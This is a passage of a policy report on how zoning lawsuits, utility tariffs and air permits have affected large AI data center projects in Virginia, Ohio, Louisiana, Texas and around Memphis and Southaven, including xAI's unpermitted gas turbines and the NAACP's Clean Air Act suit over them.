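The Supreme Court of Virginia has made the second part easier to meet. In *Seymour v. Roanoke County Board of Supervisors*, Justice Chafin (2022) wrote for the court that neighbors of a wildlife rehabilitation center could challenge its permit because visitors' cars caused noise, dust and repair costs on a shared driveway. In 2023 the court let homeowners challenge a planned Wegmans warehouse over expected traffic, flooding, noise and light. In a review of these cases, *The Virginia Supreme Court Has Made it Easier for Neighbors to Challenge* (2023), the law firm Williams Mullen warns developers that almost any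 nearby owner may now be able to sue. A group that wants only to preserve history has a weaker position, because the court ruled in 2021 that the loss of a historic house and open space harms everyone alike, so it has good reason to sue alongside neighbors.

The county and the developers argued that the Digital Gateway's neighbors could not identify a particular harm. Irving rejected the argument and remarked on the "sheer size" of the development, according to The Washington Times (2025).

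### From the first ruling to the end of the project

Two judges in the same courthouse reached opposite results in the two lawsuits over the rezonings. Judge Tracy Hudson dismissed the case that the Trust had joined. On August 7, 2025, Judge Irving ruled for the Oak Valley Homeowners Association and 11 individual residents and declared the rezonings void. Later that month she refused to suspend her ruling during an appeal, apart from a short pause to let the board decide what to do.

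The board and both developers appealed. On March 31, 2026, the Court of Appeals upheld Irving's decision and reversed Hudson's, so the residents had won both cases. The project's supporters then dropped out one by one:

- On April 14, the county board voted unanimously not to appeal again. It had spent more than $1.7 million defending the rezonings.
- On April 29, Compass withdrew. Compass Datacenters' *Statement Regarding Digital Gateway Project* (2026) blames "recent legal actions and compounding regulatory hurdles."
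- QTS appealed alone to the Supreme Court of Virginia, but dropped the case on July 2.

That ended the project, and the land kept its original rural zoning.

The landowners who had agreed to sell owed more in property taxes because their land had risen in value, but most had not been paid for the land. Mary Ann Ghadban, who had persuaded many of her neighbors to join the sale, sued QTS in federal court, alleging that it had completed a purchase from only one family. QTS also sued, accusing landowners of trying to escape binding contracts, according to Quartz (2026).

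### Whether the county could have voted again

A county can cure defective notice by advertising correctly, holding a new hearing and voting again. Nearby Fairfax County corrected a different procedural defect by voting again in 2023. The Supreme Court of Virginia ruled that March that the county's new zoning ordinance was invalid because the board had adopted it at a virtual meeting. The board adopted it again in person on May 9.

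Fairfax could repair its mistake in about two months because its board still wanted the ordinance. In Prince William, the original vote had been 4-3, and Jefferson had since replaced Wheeler as chair. In the district that includes much of the site, both candidates in a November 2025 special election promised to oppose the project. Opposition to new data centers among Virginia voters also rose from 24 percent in 2023 to 59 percent in 2026, according to a Washington Post-Schar School poll cited by the American Battlefield Trust. The developers could have applied again, but the lawsuits had delayed the project long enough for it to lose its political support, and they would have faced a much less friendly board.

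### Virginia's bar on moratoria and Loudoun County's alternative

Opponents in many other states would first ask their county for a moratorium, but *Board of Supervisors v. Horne* (1975), which voided Fairfax County's freeze on development plans, makes that difficult in Virginia. In *Matthews v. Board of Zoning Appeals* (1977), the Supreme Court of Virginia also struck down an interim ordinance that put all of Greene County in a single zoning district. The court found the ordinance arbitrary, partly because it bore no relation to the eight-district plan that the county later adopted. Bommarito concludes that Virginia localities can neither freeze applications nor use makeshift zoning to achieve the same result. The legislature could give them these powers but has not.

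Fluvanna County nonetheless adopted a moratorium in September 2025, and the city of Chesapeake approved an eight-month pause in July 2026, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026). *Horne* makes both measures vulnerable if a developer sues.

Loudoun County, which has more than 250 data centers, chose a safer and slower method. On March 18, 2025, after more than a year of work, its board ended data centers' by-right status in three industrial districts. Loudoun County's *Phase 1* project plan explains that developers in those districts now need a special exception. The elected board therefore decides on each proposal instead of county staff.

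This tool leaves gaps that a moratorium would not. Developers could keep filing by-right applications while the county prepared the change, and the board let certain applications already in progress continue under the old rules. It also does not stop anyone from applying. In July 2026 the Loudoun board asked its staff to prepare a temporary pause on applications after all, with a legal analysis from the county attorney, for its September 15 meeting.

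Prince William began a similar change in June 2026. Since 2016 it had allowed data centers by right in a special zone near high-voltage power lines. A draft attached to Prince William Board of County Supervisors' *Res. No. 26-374* (2026) would require a special use permit for new data centers, with a vote planned for September. It would protect projects whose developers already had approval and had spent substantially in reliance on it. Developers could also keep by-right treatment for a project by filing plans within 90 days after the change and spending substantially on them. This option could set off a rush of applications.

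Ending by-right status also gives residents more chances to sue. A special exception requires a public hearing and notice of that hearing, and residents can challenge an approval over errors in the notice. Staff usually approve by-right site plans without a hearing.

### What procedural suits can achieve

The Digital Gateway suits delayed a giant project for two and a half years and then ended it, partly because legal uncertainty can disrupt land sales and financing. The president of the Oak Valley association told The Washington Times that the purchase contracts depended on resolving every legal challenge. Williams Mullen similarly warns that even a weak suit can make it harder for a project to raise money.

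Suits about the merits are much harder to win, because courts defer to a board's judgment about land use. The Oak Valley residents also challenged the 2022 change to the comprehensive plan, arguing that the board had a duty to listen to and consider public comments. The Court of Appeals ruled against them on July 22, 2025, and would not examine whether supervisors had paid attention at the hearing. Sixteen days later, Irving ruled for them on the rezonings, enforcing the requirements for the dates of newspaper advertisements.

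Opponents therefore depend on officials' mistakes. If the clerk had confirmed one advertisement and the county had released the text on time, the residents would have lost their strongest argument. Other counties can now follow the rules more carefully, though opponents can still look for different errors. In Orange County, Virginia, the Trust and its partners are challenging Wilderness Crossing, a development near another Civil War battlefield that would include data centers. In September 2025 a judge dismissed three of their seven claims but let four proceed, including those about the rezoning process and public hearings.

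Developers and landowners can use the same notice rules to challenge building restrictions. When Loudoun County rewrote its zoning ordinance in 2003, landowners filed more than 200 lawsuits. Although the county had mailed about 64,000 letters explaining the changes, the Supreme Court of Virginia found its newspaper notices inadequate in 2005, partly because they described the affected land only as "most of" certain properties in the western part of the county, according to FindLaw's *Gas Mart Corporation v. Board of Supervisors of Loudoun County*. A county that ends by-right status for data centers must also advertise that change correctly.

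## Ohio and Louisiana: how utility commissions handle requests for power on this scale

While a county board decides what can be built on a site, a utility commission mostly decides who pays to bring power to it, so it is more likely to impose strict terms than to refuse a request. In Ohio, a utility stopped signing up new data centers around Columbus for 28 months, and the state commission then had it resume on much stricter terms. In Louisiana, the local utility needed the commission's approval for three gas plants before it could serve Meta's Hyperion campus, and the commission approved them by a 4-1 vote.

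### AEP Ohio's freeze

AEP Ohio delivers electricity to much of the state, including the area around Columbus, where Amazon, Google and Meta have large data centers. In March 2023 it stopped signing service agreements with new data center customers in central Ohio. Developers could still join a first-come, first-served queue, but the utility promised them nothing. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a brief from a free-market think tank, criticizes AEP Ohio for acting without the approval of its regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio. Google complained that the utility waited more than a year to notify the commission, which it did in a May 2024 application for new data center terms.

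Central Ohio was short of transmission lines. The commission, usually called PUCO, explained in its July 2025 order that the region imports its electricity over the high-voltage network. Demand there peaked at about 4,000 megawatts in 2023, including 600 from data centers. AEP Ohio had already contracted to supply another 4,400 megawatts by 2030, nearly all of it to data centers. More than 50 other customers were waiting in the queue, requesting over 30,000 megawatts.

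AEP Ohio's planners had estimated that adding 1,500 megawatts to a 10,000-megawatt load would overload equipment across the region, and that adding 4,500 would require three new 765-kilovolt lines, the largest type in the American grid. The utility argued that agreeing to serve everyone would have risked a voltage collapse and blackouts for its existing customers.

### The terms the commission adopted

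Two groups offered PUCO rival settlements in October 2024. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta's subsidiary Sidecat signed one with a manufacturers' group and several energy companies. AEP Ohio signed the other with the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate, Walmart and others (PUCO 2025, decision announcement). The commissioners voted 5-0 for AEP Ohio's settlement on July 9, 2025 (PUCO 2025, meeting minutes).

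| Term | Technology companies' proposal | Tariff adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Any new load above 50 MW, if AEP Ohio proves a local transmission shortage | New data center loads above 25 MW |
| Minimum monthly demand charge | Up to 75, 80 or 85 percent of contracted capacity, depending on the contract | Up to 85 percent of contracted capacity |
| Contract length | Ramp-up of up to 4 years, plus 8, 10 or 12 years | Ramp-up of up to 4 years, plus 8 years |
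| Early exit | After year 5 with a one-year fee, or after year 7 or 9 with no fee | Five years after the ramp-up, with a fee of three years' minimum charges |
| Capacity a customer can pass to another | Up to 50 percent | Up to 25 percent |

Even the technology companies had accepted long contracts and high minimum payments. They objected mainly that the utility's version applied only to data centers, including those in places where the grid had spare capacity.

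The tariff took effect on July 23, 2025. Before receiving a contract, a developer must control its land and pay between $10,000 and $100,000 for a grid study. It must also prove that it can pay. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* requires collateral equal to half of the total minimum charges over the life of the contract, unless the customer has both a high credit rating (at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's) and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. PUCO softened this requirement by letting a financial sponsor meet it if the sponsor also signs the contract.

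### What a 500-megawatt contract costs

AEP Ohio's largest customers pay for transmission mainly according to demand, the highest rate at which they draw power during the month. The utility's September 2026 tariff book lists a price of $6.74 per kilowatt per month for customers connected at transmission voltage (AEP Ohio, 2026). A developer might contract for 500 megawatts but use only 100 after the ramp-up.

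- The minimum is 85 percent of 500 megawatts, or 425 megawatts (425,000 kilowatts).
- The monthly charge is 425,000 × $6.74, or about $2.86 million.
- Without a minimum, the charge for 100 megawatts would be 100,000 × $6.74, or $674,000.

The developer therefore pays for 425 megawatts, more than four times what it uses, and the difference costs it about $26 million a year. These figures exclude the price of the electricity itself and some smaller charges.

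For data centers, the longer contract is a bigger change than the 85 percent minimum. AEP Ohio's general tariff already sets a minimum of about 60 percent, but its first contract can be as short as one year. A data center with a four-year ramp-up must commit to 12 years. At September 2026 prices, its minimum transmission charges over that period would total about $373 million. A developer without strong credit would have to provide about $186 million in collateral around the time it signed. The data center could leave after year nine at the earliest, for a fee of about $103 million.

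These terms are hard on speculators, who reserve power at several sites in the hope of selling one to a technology company. A place in the old queue cost them almost nothing, but reserving three 500-megawatt sites would now tie up more than half a billion dollars.

The tariff is much less of a burden for a well-funded AI laboratory. Its training cluster runs near full power for long periods, and the minimum charge adds nothing to the bill of a customer that uses more than 85 percent of its contracted capacity. Even if the cluster sat idle, transmission charges of about $34 million a year would be small compared with the billions of dollars it costs to build a site of this size. The biggest technology companies can also avoid the collateral by showing their credit ratings and cash. A younger AI company may need one of them to co-sign, so the tariff probably gives established companies an advantage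 over new ones.

### How much of the lost demand was real

Requests for power fell at each step of the new process.

| Stage | Megawatts | What developers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Queue before the tariff | More than 30,000 | Submit a request |
| Study requests, September 2025 | 13,023 | Name a site, control the land and pay the study fee |
| Signed contracts, February 2026 | 5,642 | Accept the tariff's terms and show that they could pay |

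AEP Ohio presented the decline as proof that the tariff had filtered out speculative projects. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reported that the president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association replied sharply that the utility had never used the 30,000 figure as a planning forecast. The utility's own documents support that claim. In September 2025 its parent company, AEP (2025), told the regional grid operator, PJM, that the Ohio queue had reached 38 gigawatts, but it based its forecast only on the 13 gigawatts of study requests and then cut that to 11.1.

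The requests for roughly 17,000 megawatts that were dropped at the first step were probably mostly speculative. A company ready to spend billions on a data center would not abandon it over a $100,000 fee. Some real projects must have dropped out too, since developers had waited up to 28 months and knew by then what the contract would require. A few had decided to generate their own power.

The second drop, of about 7,400 megawatts, is harder to interpret because developers learned of long delays just before they had to decide. In a letter to customers that November, AEP Ohio (2025) said it could not reliably serve any of the 13,023 megawatts until a new 765-kilovolt line from Indiana, or a similar project, was ready around late 2031. Of that total, 4,353 megawatts in central Ohio also needed a second major project, for which the utility used a planning date of 2033. AEP Ohio could not ask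 PJM to start choosing that project until customers had signed contracts. Developers who needed the second project therefore had to commit to at least eight years before anyone knew which line would serve them, or when.

A serious AI company could reasonably reject that offer even if it accepted the price. In central Ohio, signed contracts fell about 4,970 megawatts short of the study requests, slightly more than the amount facing the 2033 date. The similar amounts suggest that the projects facing that date may be the ones that did not sign, but the totals do not show which projects signed. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* (2026) also reported that the signed projects expected service by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the November letter. The tariff probably removed many speculative requests, while the wait for transmission probably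 removed an unknown amount of real demand, perhaps several gigawatts.

Data centers kept growing in Ohio despite the tariff. AEP Ohio has signed contracts with them for 17,861 megawatts, including 12,219 from before the tariff took effect. The utility's customers together have used between 8,000 and 10,500 megawatts at peak in recent years. If developers build everything they have contracted for, data centers alone will need roughly twice that.

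### Louisiana's vote on power for Hyperion

Hyperion is Meta's AI campus in Richland Parish, in rural northeastern Louisiana. Meta announced it in December 2024 as a $10 billion project, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said it could grow to 5 gigawatts. The local utility, Entergy Louisiana, did not have enough power plants to serve it. In October 2024, Entergy asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to certify three new gas plants totaling 2,262 megawatts, at a cost of about $3.2 billion.

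Louisiana's commissioners had a more direct veto than Ohio's. AEP Ohio owns no power plants, because Ohio separates generation from delivery. Entergy owns its plants and recovers their cost through customers' bills. Before it builds one, the commission must find that the plant serves the public convenience and necessity. If the commissioners had refused, Entergy could not have been sure of recovering the cost, and Meta would have had to shrink the campus, arrange its own power or move to another state.

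The commission approved the plants on August 20, 2025, with only Commissioner Davante Lewis voting against. It accepted a settlement between Entergy, the commission's staff and several other parties. Meta committed to a 15-year contract with minimum charges meant to cover the cost of the plants during that period. Entergy agreed to pursue up to 1,500 megawatts of solar power, and Meta promised money to help poorer customers with their bills.

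Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer group, focused on what would happen after Meta's 15-year contract ends. Gas plants usually run for 30 years or more, so if Meta leaves then, other customers could have to pay for plants they do not need. Those customers would also share the cost of a roughly $550 million transmission line from the start. Because much of the contract was confidential, outsiders could not easily check whether its protections were adequate.

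Entergy answered that Meta's payments would help cover the fixed costs of the whole system and that the new plants would remain useful to everyone. This is plausible, since a utility can use a gas plant to replace an older one or to serve new customers. But nobody can know in 2025 how much 2,262 more megawatts of gas power will be worth in the 2040s. Walmart raised a similar concern in Ohio, where customers pay for transmission lines over several decades but a data center can leave much sooner.

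The worry about long-term commitment grew in October 2025, when Meta moved the campus into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The funds own 80 percent of the venture, and Meta leases the buildings for an initial term of four years, with options to extend. Meta's guarantee to the investors would make leaving early expensive, but the initial lease is much shorter than the power contract.

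Hyperion's demand for electricity has since grown. In March 2026 Entergy and Meta announced an agreement for seven more gas plants, with a combined capacity of about 5,200 megawatts. These plants also needed the commission's approval. A commissioner who has doubts about the expansion must weigh them against the fact that the campus is already under construction.

### Terms in other states

Commissions in Idaho, Arkansas and Wyoming had approved special terms for cryptocurrency miners before Ohio acted, and PUCO cited all three as examples. Since 2024, states have applied similar ideas to much larger AI sites, though they disagree about whether to single out data centers.

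In February 2025 Indiana's utility commission approved terms for Indiana Michigan Power, another AEP company, that apply to any sufficiently large customer. Data center companies had supported this approach in Ohio. A steel mill that needs a new power line creates some of the same financial risk as a data center, so a rule based on size is easier to defend against a claim of discrimination.

**Virginia.** Dominion, the main utility in the Loudoun County area, proposed a separate rate class for customers with at least 25 megawatts of demand that use power at a steady, high rate. The proposal included 14-year contracts and an exit fee, according to EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electricity industry. The state commission approved a version in November 2025, to begin in 2027. Customers must pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for,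 and at least 60 percent of the generation. A customer that reserved 500 megawatts and used 100 would pay for 425 megawatts of transmission and distribution capacity, as in Ohio, and for 300 megawatts of generation. Ohio's minimum leaves out generation, so Virginia's could cost an idle site much more.

In Texas, the legislature set the terms itself in Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. The law generally covers new loads of 75 megawatts or more on the state's main grid. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for a study, prove that they control the site and disclose whether they are making a similar request elsewhere in Texas. The disclosure rule targets duplicate applications, which make future demand look larger than it is. Sites that connect after 2025 must also be able to cut their power use in a grid emergency. A short interruption would delay a training run,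 but a company can save its progress and resume, so this requirement is unlikely to keep a frontier cluster out of Texas.

Senate Bill 6 gives the Texas commission one power of refusal. The commission can reject or attach conditions to a large new customer's plan to take electricity directly from an existing power plant, because the plant might otherwise have supplied everyone else. The customer can still apply for an ordinary grid connection.

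No state commission appears to have refused outright to let a utility serve a frontier training site. Kentucky's commission came fairly close in 2023, when it rejected a contract for a 250-megawatt cryptocurrency mine, but it objected to the discount the contract gave the mine. In December 2025, Michigan's commission approved contracts for a 1.4-gigawatt Stargate site. It attached conditions but did not hold the full hearing that opponents wanted.

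This record partly reflects how such cases begin. A commission usually sees a large contract after the utility and the customer have agreed on it, so both want it approved. The utility also earns a return on the equipment it builds. Consumer groups may oppose the contract, but they mostly argue about costs, and the developer can often meet that objection by paying more.

### The duty to serve

A utility must serve the customers in its territory in return for its monopoly. Ohio law requires AEP Ohio to provide adequate service and meet customers' reasonable needs. Google, Sidecat and the energy company One Power argued that the freeze violated this duty. Sidecat, One Power and the manufacturers' group added that the utility had admitted, by imposing the freeze, that it could not serve everyone. Google also pointed out that AEP Ohio had kept accepting other kinds of customers.

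AEP Ohio replied that the law requires only reasonable service, and that no utility has to endanger its existing customers to take on a new one. It relied on an earlier Ohio dispute in which a utility could not supply Ormet, an aluminum company, without making service less reliable for others. But PUCO found that the utility in that case was failing to provide adequate service, so the precedent helps AEP Ohio less than the company suggested. A shortage may excuse a utility from connecting a customer immediately, but it may also justify letting another supplier serve that customer.

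AEP Ohio had a better argument about money, since courts have held that a commission cannot force a utility to extend its network without adequate compensation. That rule supports a demand for long contracts and collateral, but it gives the utility little reason to refuse a developer that accepts them.

### Discrimination and the evidence for a separate class

Ohio also prohibits utilities from discriminating unduly among customers. A utility can charge or treat groups of customers differently if it has a reasonable basis, such as a difference in the cost or difficulty of serving them. PUCO found several such differences between data centers and other customers. Data centers request enormous amounts of power in one area and use it around the clock. They also face the same business risks, so a fall in demand for computing, or a large gain in efficiency, could lead many of them to cut back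 at once.

The shared risk is a good reason for special treatment, because a utility does not expect its factories, hospitals and offices to all leave together. Another of PUCO's reasons was that operators could move mobile data centers elsewhere. That concern is sensible for cryptocurrency machines in shipping containers but hardly applies to a gigawatt campus for frontier AI.

The manufacturers took their discrimination claim to the Ohio Supreme Court in November 2025. In *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association warns that utilities could use the precedent against other industries. On March 24, 2026, the state's consumer advocate filed a brief defending the tariff (Scioto Post, 2026). The tariff was still in AEP Ohio's rate book that September.

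The opponents' complaint about evidence may be more troublesome for the commission. Sidecat said that AEP Ohio produced only a one-page summary of three scenarios to justify both the freeze and the tariff. PUCO also had testimony from the utility's planners, and found the summary and testimony together sufficient. For the far more thorough November 2025 study, engineers simulated the failure of each part of the network, and then of one part after another, to see whether the remaining equipment could carry the load. But they finished it four months after PUCO ruled. Judges normally review a commission's decision on the evidence it had at the time, although they give its technical findings considerable deference.

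A constitutional challenge would be even harder to win. Under the equal protection clause, courts give rate classes the same lenient *rational-basis review* they give moratoria. The US Supreme Court explained in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that any reasonably conceivable justification is enough and that the state does not have to produce evidence for it. A separate rate class for data centers above 25 megawatts would almost certainly survive. State utility law is the more serious limit, because it requires a commission to base different treatment on a real difference in service.

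That requirement would make it difficult for a commission to refuse power because it objected to AI training. The commission could still require equipment to protect the grid, or more collateral from a customer that seemed likely to fail. But two sites with the same demand, reliability and finances impose the same burden on the utility, even if only one trains frontier models. Ordinary utility statutes do not clearly authorize a commission to reject only that one.

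### When a shortage justifies delay

PUCO accepted the freeze as a temporary measure and ordered AEP Ohio to end it once the tariff took effect. The commission cited its 2023 decision that a utility could reasonably pause new requests during a commission case while still processing those it had already approved. AEP Ohio had likewise honored its existing contracts and kept a queue for everyone else. A utility that froze applications without evidence of a shortage, skipped over customers it disliked, or made no plan to expand the network would have a much weaker case.

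When the freeze ended, developers gained the right to a study and a contract, but under AEP Ohio's tariff, service does not begin until the utility has enough capacity. If the new line is late, a customer can ask PUCO to adjust the length of its contract, but that will not bring the electricity any sooner. Much of the schedule is also outside the state's control, because PJM selects major transmission projects under federal oversight. Even if no official refused its request, a developer that joined the queue in March 2023 and stayed in it could wait until late 2031, more than eight and a half years.

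## Memphis and New Albany: training sites that generate their own power

A developer that cannot wait until the 2030s for a transmission line can build its own power plant. xAI, the Elon Musk company that is now SpaceX's AI division, did this for its Colossus sites around Memphis, Tennessee. Meta hired a pipeline company to do it at its Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio. Both developers needed much less from the local utility, but a gas plant is subject to other regulators. xAI ran dozens of turbines without an air permit, and a lawsuit over them was still pending in late 2026.

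### Colossus 1 and the county's permit

xAI announced its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in June 2024 and began training models there that summer. The building was a former appliance factory, and the local utility could supply only about 8 megawatts at first and 50 by August. In November 2024 the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that generates most of the region's electricity, approved 150 megawatts, which reached the site in May 2025. Until then xAI made up the difference with gas turbines mounted on trailers.

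In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, released thermal images of more than 30 unpermitted turbines at the site, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. Officials in Shelby County, which handles air permits for Memphis, maintained that the turbines did not need a permit. After local protests, the county issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, when Colossus 1 had been training models for about a year.

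### Across the state line to Southaven

xAI put the power plant for its second data center, Colossus 2, about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. The move gave the decision on permits to a Mississippi agency, although the exhaust reaches Tennessee too.

On July 25, 2025, xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that it planned to start with temporary turbines. The department replied four days later in a two-paragraph letter, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The department considered the turbines exempt from permits because they would stay on trailers and each would remain for less than 12 months. xAI was installing them by August 1, and by November the first 18 were powering Colossus 2.

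The company then kept adding turbines. It gave the state no advance notice, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, and the department told the news outlet in May 2026 that none was necessary.

| Date | Turbines without permits | Related event |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | One month after the state's letter |
| December 2025 | 27 | Colossus 2 in operation since October |
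| April 14, 2026 | 33 | NAACP sues |
| May 2026 | 46 | NAACP asks the court to halt the turbines |
| June 2026 | 57 | Justice Department asks the court to dismiss the suit |
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | Last date on which the state allowed new arrivals |
| August 31, 2026 | 58 | xAI has removed the first 11 |

The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists expected outputs for the 69 turbines that total about 1,700 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 in late November, with cooling and other overhead added, is between 1,500 and 1,870 megawatts. On paper, the temporary turbines could have powered the entire site, though they may not all have run at once.

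In the order, dated July 30, 2026, the state and xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech agreed on a retirement date for every turbine. The state also agreed that the turbines had not violated its permit rules. Most turbines must stop within 12 months of arrival, but 13 of the cleaner models may run past that limit until December 31, 2026. *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (Hardiman, 2026) reported the first removals. The schedule still lets 42 turbines, rated at 1,200 megawatts, operate into 2027, the last of them until July 14. Memphis Flyer's *Environmental groups call out SpaceXAI and MDEQ over agreed order* reported the groups' objection that the order would prolong illegal pollution for another year.

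### The Clean Air Act permit for a gas plant

The federal Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a major new source of air pollution. In an area that meets federal air quality standards, as the county around Southaven officially does, the main permit is the *Prevention of Significant Deterioration* permit. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) puts the threshold at 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant. The threshold applies to a plant's potential to emit, which generally means its emissions if it ran at full capacity all year. A developer can stay below it by accepting an enforceable limit on the plant's operating hours or emissions.

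State agencies issue most of these permits. An applicant must use computer models to show that its plant will not push pollution above federal standards. It must also meet emission limits based on the best available control technology, which the agency decides case by case after weighing cost. The agency must give the public a chance to comment. In areas that already fail the standards, the threshold is lower and the applicant must also arrange for pollution cuts elsewhere.

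According to the NAACP's brief, the 27 turbines in Southaven at the end of 2025 could emit about 1,733 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. That was nearly seven times the threshold. The permanent plant that xAI is building next to them does have a permit. Its 41 turbines will generate 1.2 gigawatts, more than twice as much power, but emit about 425 tons a year, roughly a tenth as much per megawatt.

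An air permit therefore usually changes the equipment and the schedule. MZX Tech applied in August 2025 and received its permit on March 11, 2026, less than seven months later. An agency can refuse a permit if modeling shows that the plant would violate air quality standards, but the developer can then add pollution controls, build a smaller plant or spread generation across several sites.

xAI's defense depends on an exemption for mobile sources. Each of the larger turbines weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, an analysis by a law firm. Federal emission standards treat a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it "may, however, be mounted on a vehicle for portability." The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated in January 2026,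 when it issued new standards for turbines, that such machines need permits. It also set looser emission limits for turbines that stay at a site for two years or less, which makes a temporary plant easier to permit but does not exempt it.

The EPA had already made the air permit less of an obstacle in another way. In September 2025 it said that a company could start building the parts of a site that emit no pollution before receiving the permit. A developer can therefore put up the data center itself while waiting.

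### What a citizen suit can obtain

The Clean Air Act lets private parties sue a polluter in federal court. They must first give 60 days' notice to the polluter, the state and the EPA, so that a government can act instead. The NAACP, the civil rights organization, gave notice on February 13, 2026, and sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14. A court that rules for the NAACP could grant three kinds of relief:

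- an order to stop the turbines until they have permits
- an order to install the pollution controls that a permit would require
- civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation

Only the first could interrupt training. A single violation lasting a full year would cost at most about $45 million, which is small for a company building gigawatt sites. If the court treated each of 27 turbines as a separate violation, the penalty could be up to $1.2 billion a year. But judges consider good faith when they set penalties, and xAI can cite the state's letter as evidence of it.

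On May 6, 2026, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction to shut down the turbines while the case continued. To grant one, a judge must find that the NAACP is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without it, and must weigh the public interest and the harm to xAI. xAI told the court that AI services would be "significantly disrupted," according to court papers quoted by Webull.

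On June 15 the Justice Department moved to join the suit as a plaintiff and have it dismissed, with a supporting declaration from a Pentagon official. It argued that the power plant supports AI models that the military uses. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reported in July that the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, backed the motion. He could do so without abandoning the agency's January position on permits, because the motion was about who controls enforcement. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, the department claimed an implied power to end citizen suits, similar to the power it has by statute to end fraud suits. With that power, an administration could protect any AI site it favored from private enforcement of the Clean Air Act.

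Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case on October 19 but rejected its claim that it could dismiss the suit on its own authority (The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026)). On October 30 she denied xAI's motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air quality plan, which is enforceable in federal court because the EPA approved it. Stan reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026) that she accepted the state had told xAI its view but did not consider herself bound by it.

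This removes xAI's main defense, although the judge has not yet decided whether the company is liable. xAI has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the suit. Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center represent the NAACP. As of late November, Earthjustice's list of the case's main rulings in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* included no order to stop the turbines.

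### Prometheus and its dedicated gas plants

Meta announced Prometheus in July 2025 as a 1-gigawatt AI cluster that would start operating in 2026. AEP Ohio's freeze on new data center contracts covered New Albany. Meta already had data centers and grid service there, but it wanted more power than the utility could quickly supply.

Williams, a natural gas pipeline company, agreed to build Meta two gas plants of about 200 megawatts each, together called the Socrates project. It planned to finish them in the second half of 2026, at an announced cost of about $1.6 billion. The plants supply the data center directly, so Meta does not need AEP Ohio to deliver their electricity.

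They did need approval from the Ohio Power Siting Board, which licenses power plants of 50 megawatts or more. The board approved the first one in June 2025, within months of the application and while AEP Ohio's freeze was still in force. It used an accelerated procedure that skips the full hearing normally required for a large power plant, and approval generally takes effect after 90 days unless the board suspends the application. A developer that instead signed one of AEP Ohio's new contracts might have to wait until late 2031 for power.

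Once the siting board certifies a gas plant, local governments in Ohio cannot use zoning to block it, though they keep their authority over the data center buildings. Ohio counties can keep large wind and solar projects out of designated areas, but they have no similar power over gas plants.

Socrates would supply only about 400 megawatts of the gigawatt planned for Prometheus, so Meta still depends on the grid for much of the site's power. Prometheus was not among the three largest American AI sites in Epoch AI's late-November 2026 ranking, so its operating computing capacity was below Abilene's 824 megawatts. The ranking does not show whether power supply was the reason.

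### Speed and cost

On-site power is attractive mainly because it is faster to get than a full grid connection. Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026), in *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, estimate that a developer that orders equipment carefully can start running on its own power in about 24 months, while a full grid connection takes 48 to 60. They propose batteries alongside the gas turbines, partly because an isolated plant has no large grid to absorb the sudden swings in demand that training causes. In their simulations, the combination kept a data center running reliably.

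How soon a plant can start depends on the type of generator. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, make most of the world's largest turbines, and buyers who ordered one in 2025 often faced a wait of five years or more. Smaller turbines and piston engines arrive sooner, and a company can rent trailer-mounted units almost immediately if any are available. The shorter wait for smaller turbines helps explain why xAI's permanent plant has 41 of them, averaging about 29 megawatts each, when a utility might use a few much larger ones.

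Smaller machines cost more. At the announced price, Socrates comes to about $4,000 per kilowatt of capacity. Entergy's three plants for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana were expected to cost about $1,400 per kilowatt. The comparison is rough, because an isolated site needs spare machines and other equipment that a plant on the grid can do without. A simple estimate of the price of on-site electricity assumes that the plant runs at 90 percent of capacity, that its owner recovers 10 percent of the construction cost each year, and that gas costs $4 per million British thermal units (Btu):

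- Construction adds $400 per kilowatt a year. Spread over 7,884 hours, that is about 5.1 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- A small turbine burns roughly 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, which adds 4 cents for fuel.
- The total is about 9.1 cents, before maintenance.

American industrial customers paid an average of a little over 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in 2024. Each extra cent adds about $32 million a year to the cost of power from a 400-megawatt plant. Even a premium of several cents would be minor for an AI company, since a fully equipped site of that size costs well over $10 billion and earns nothing until it has electricity.

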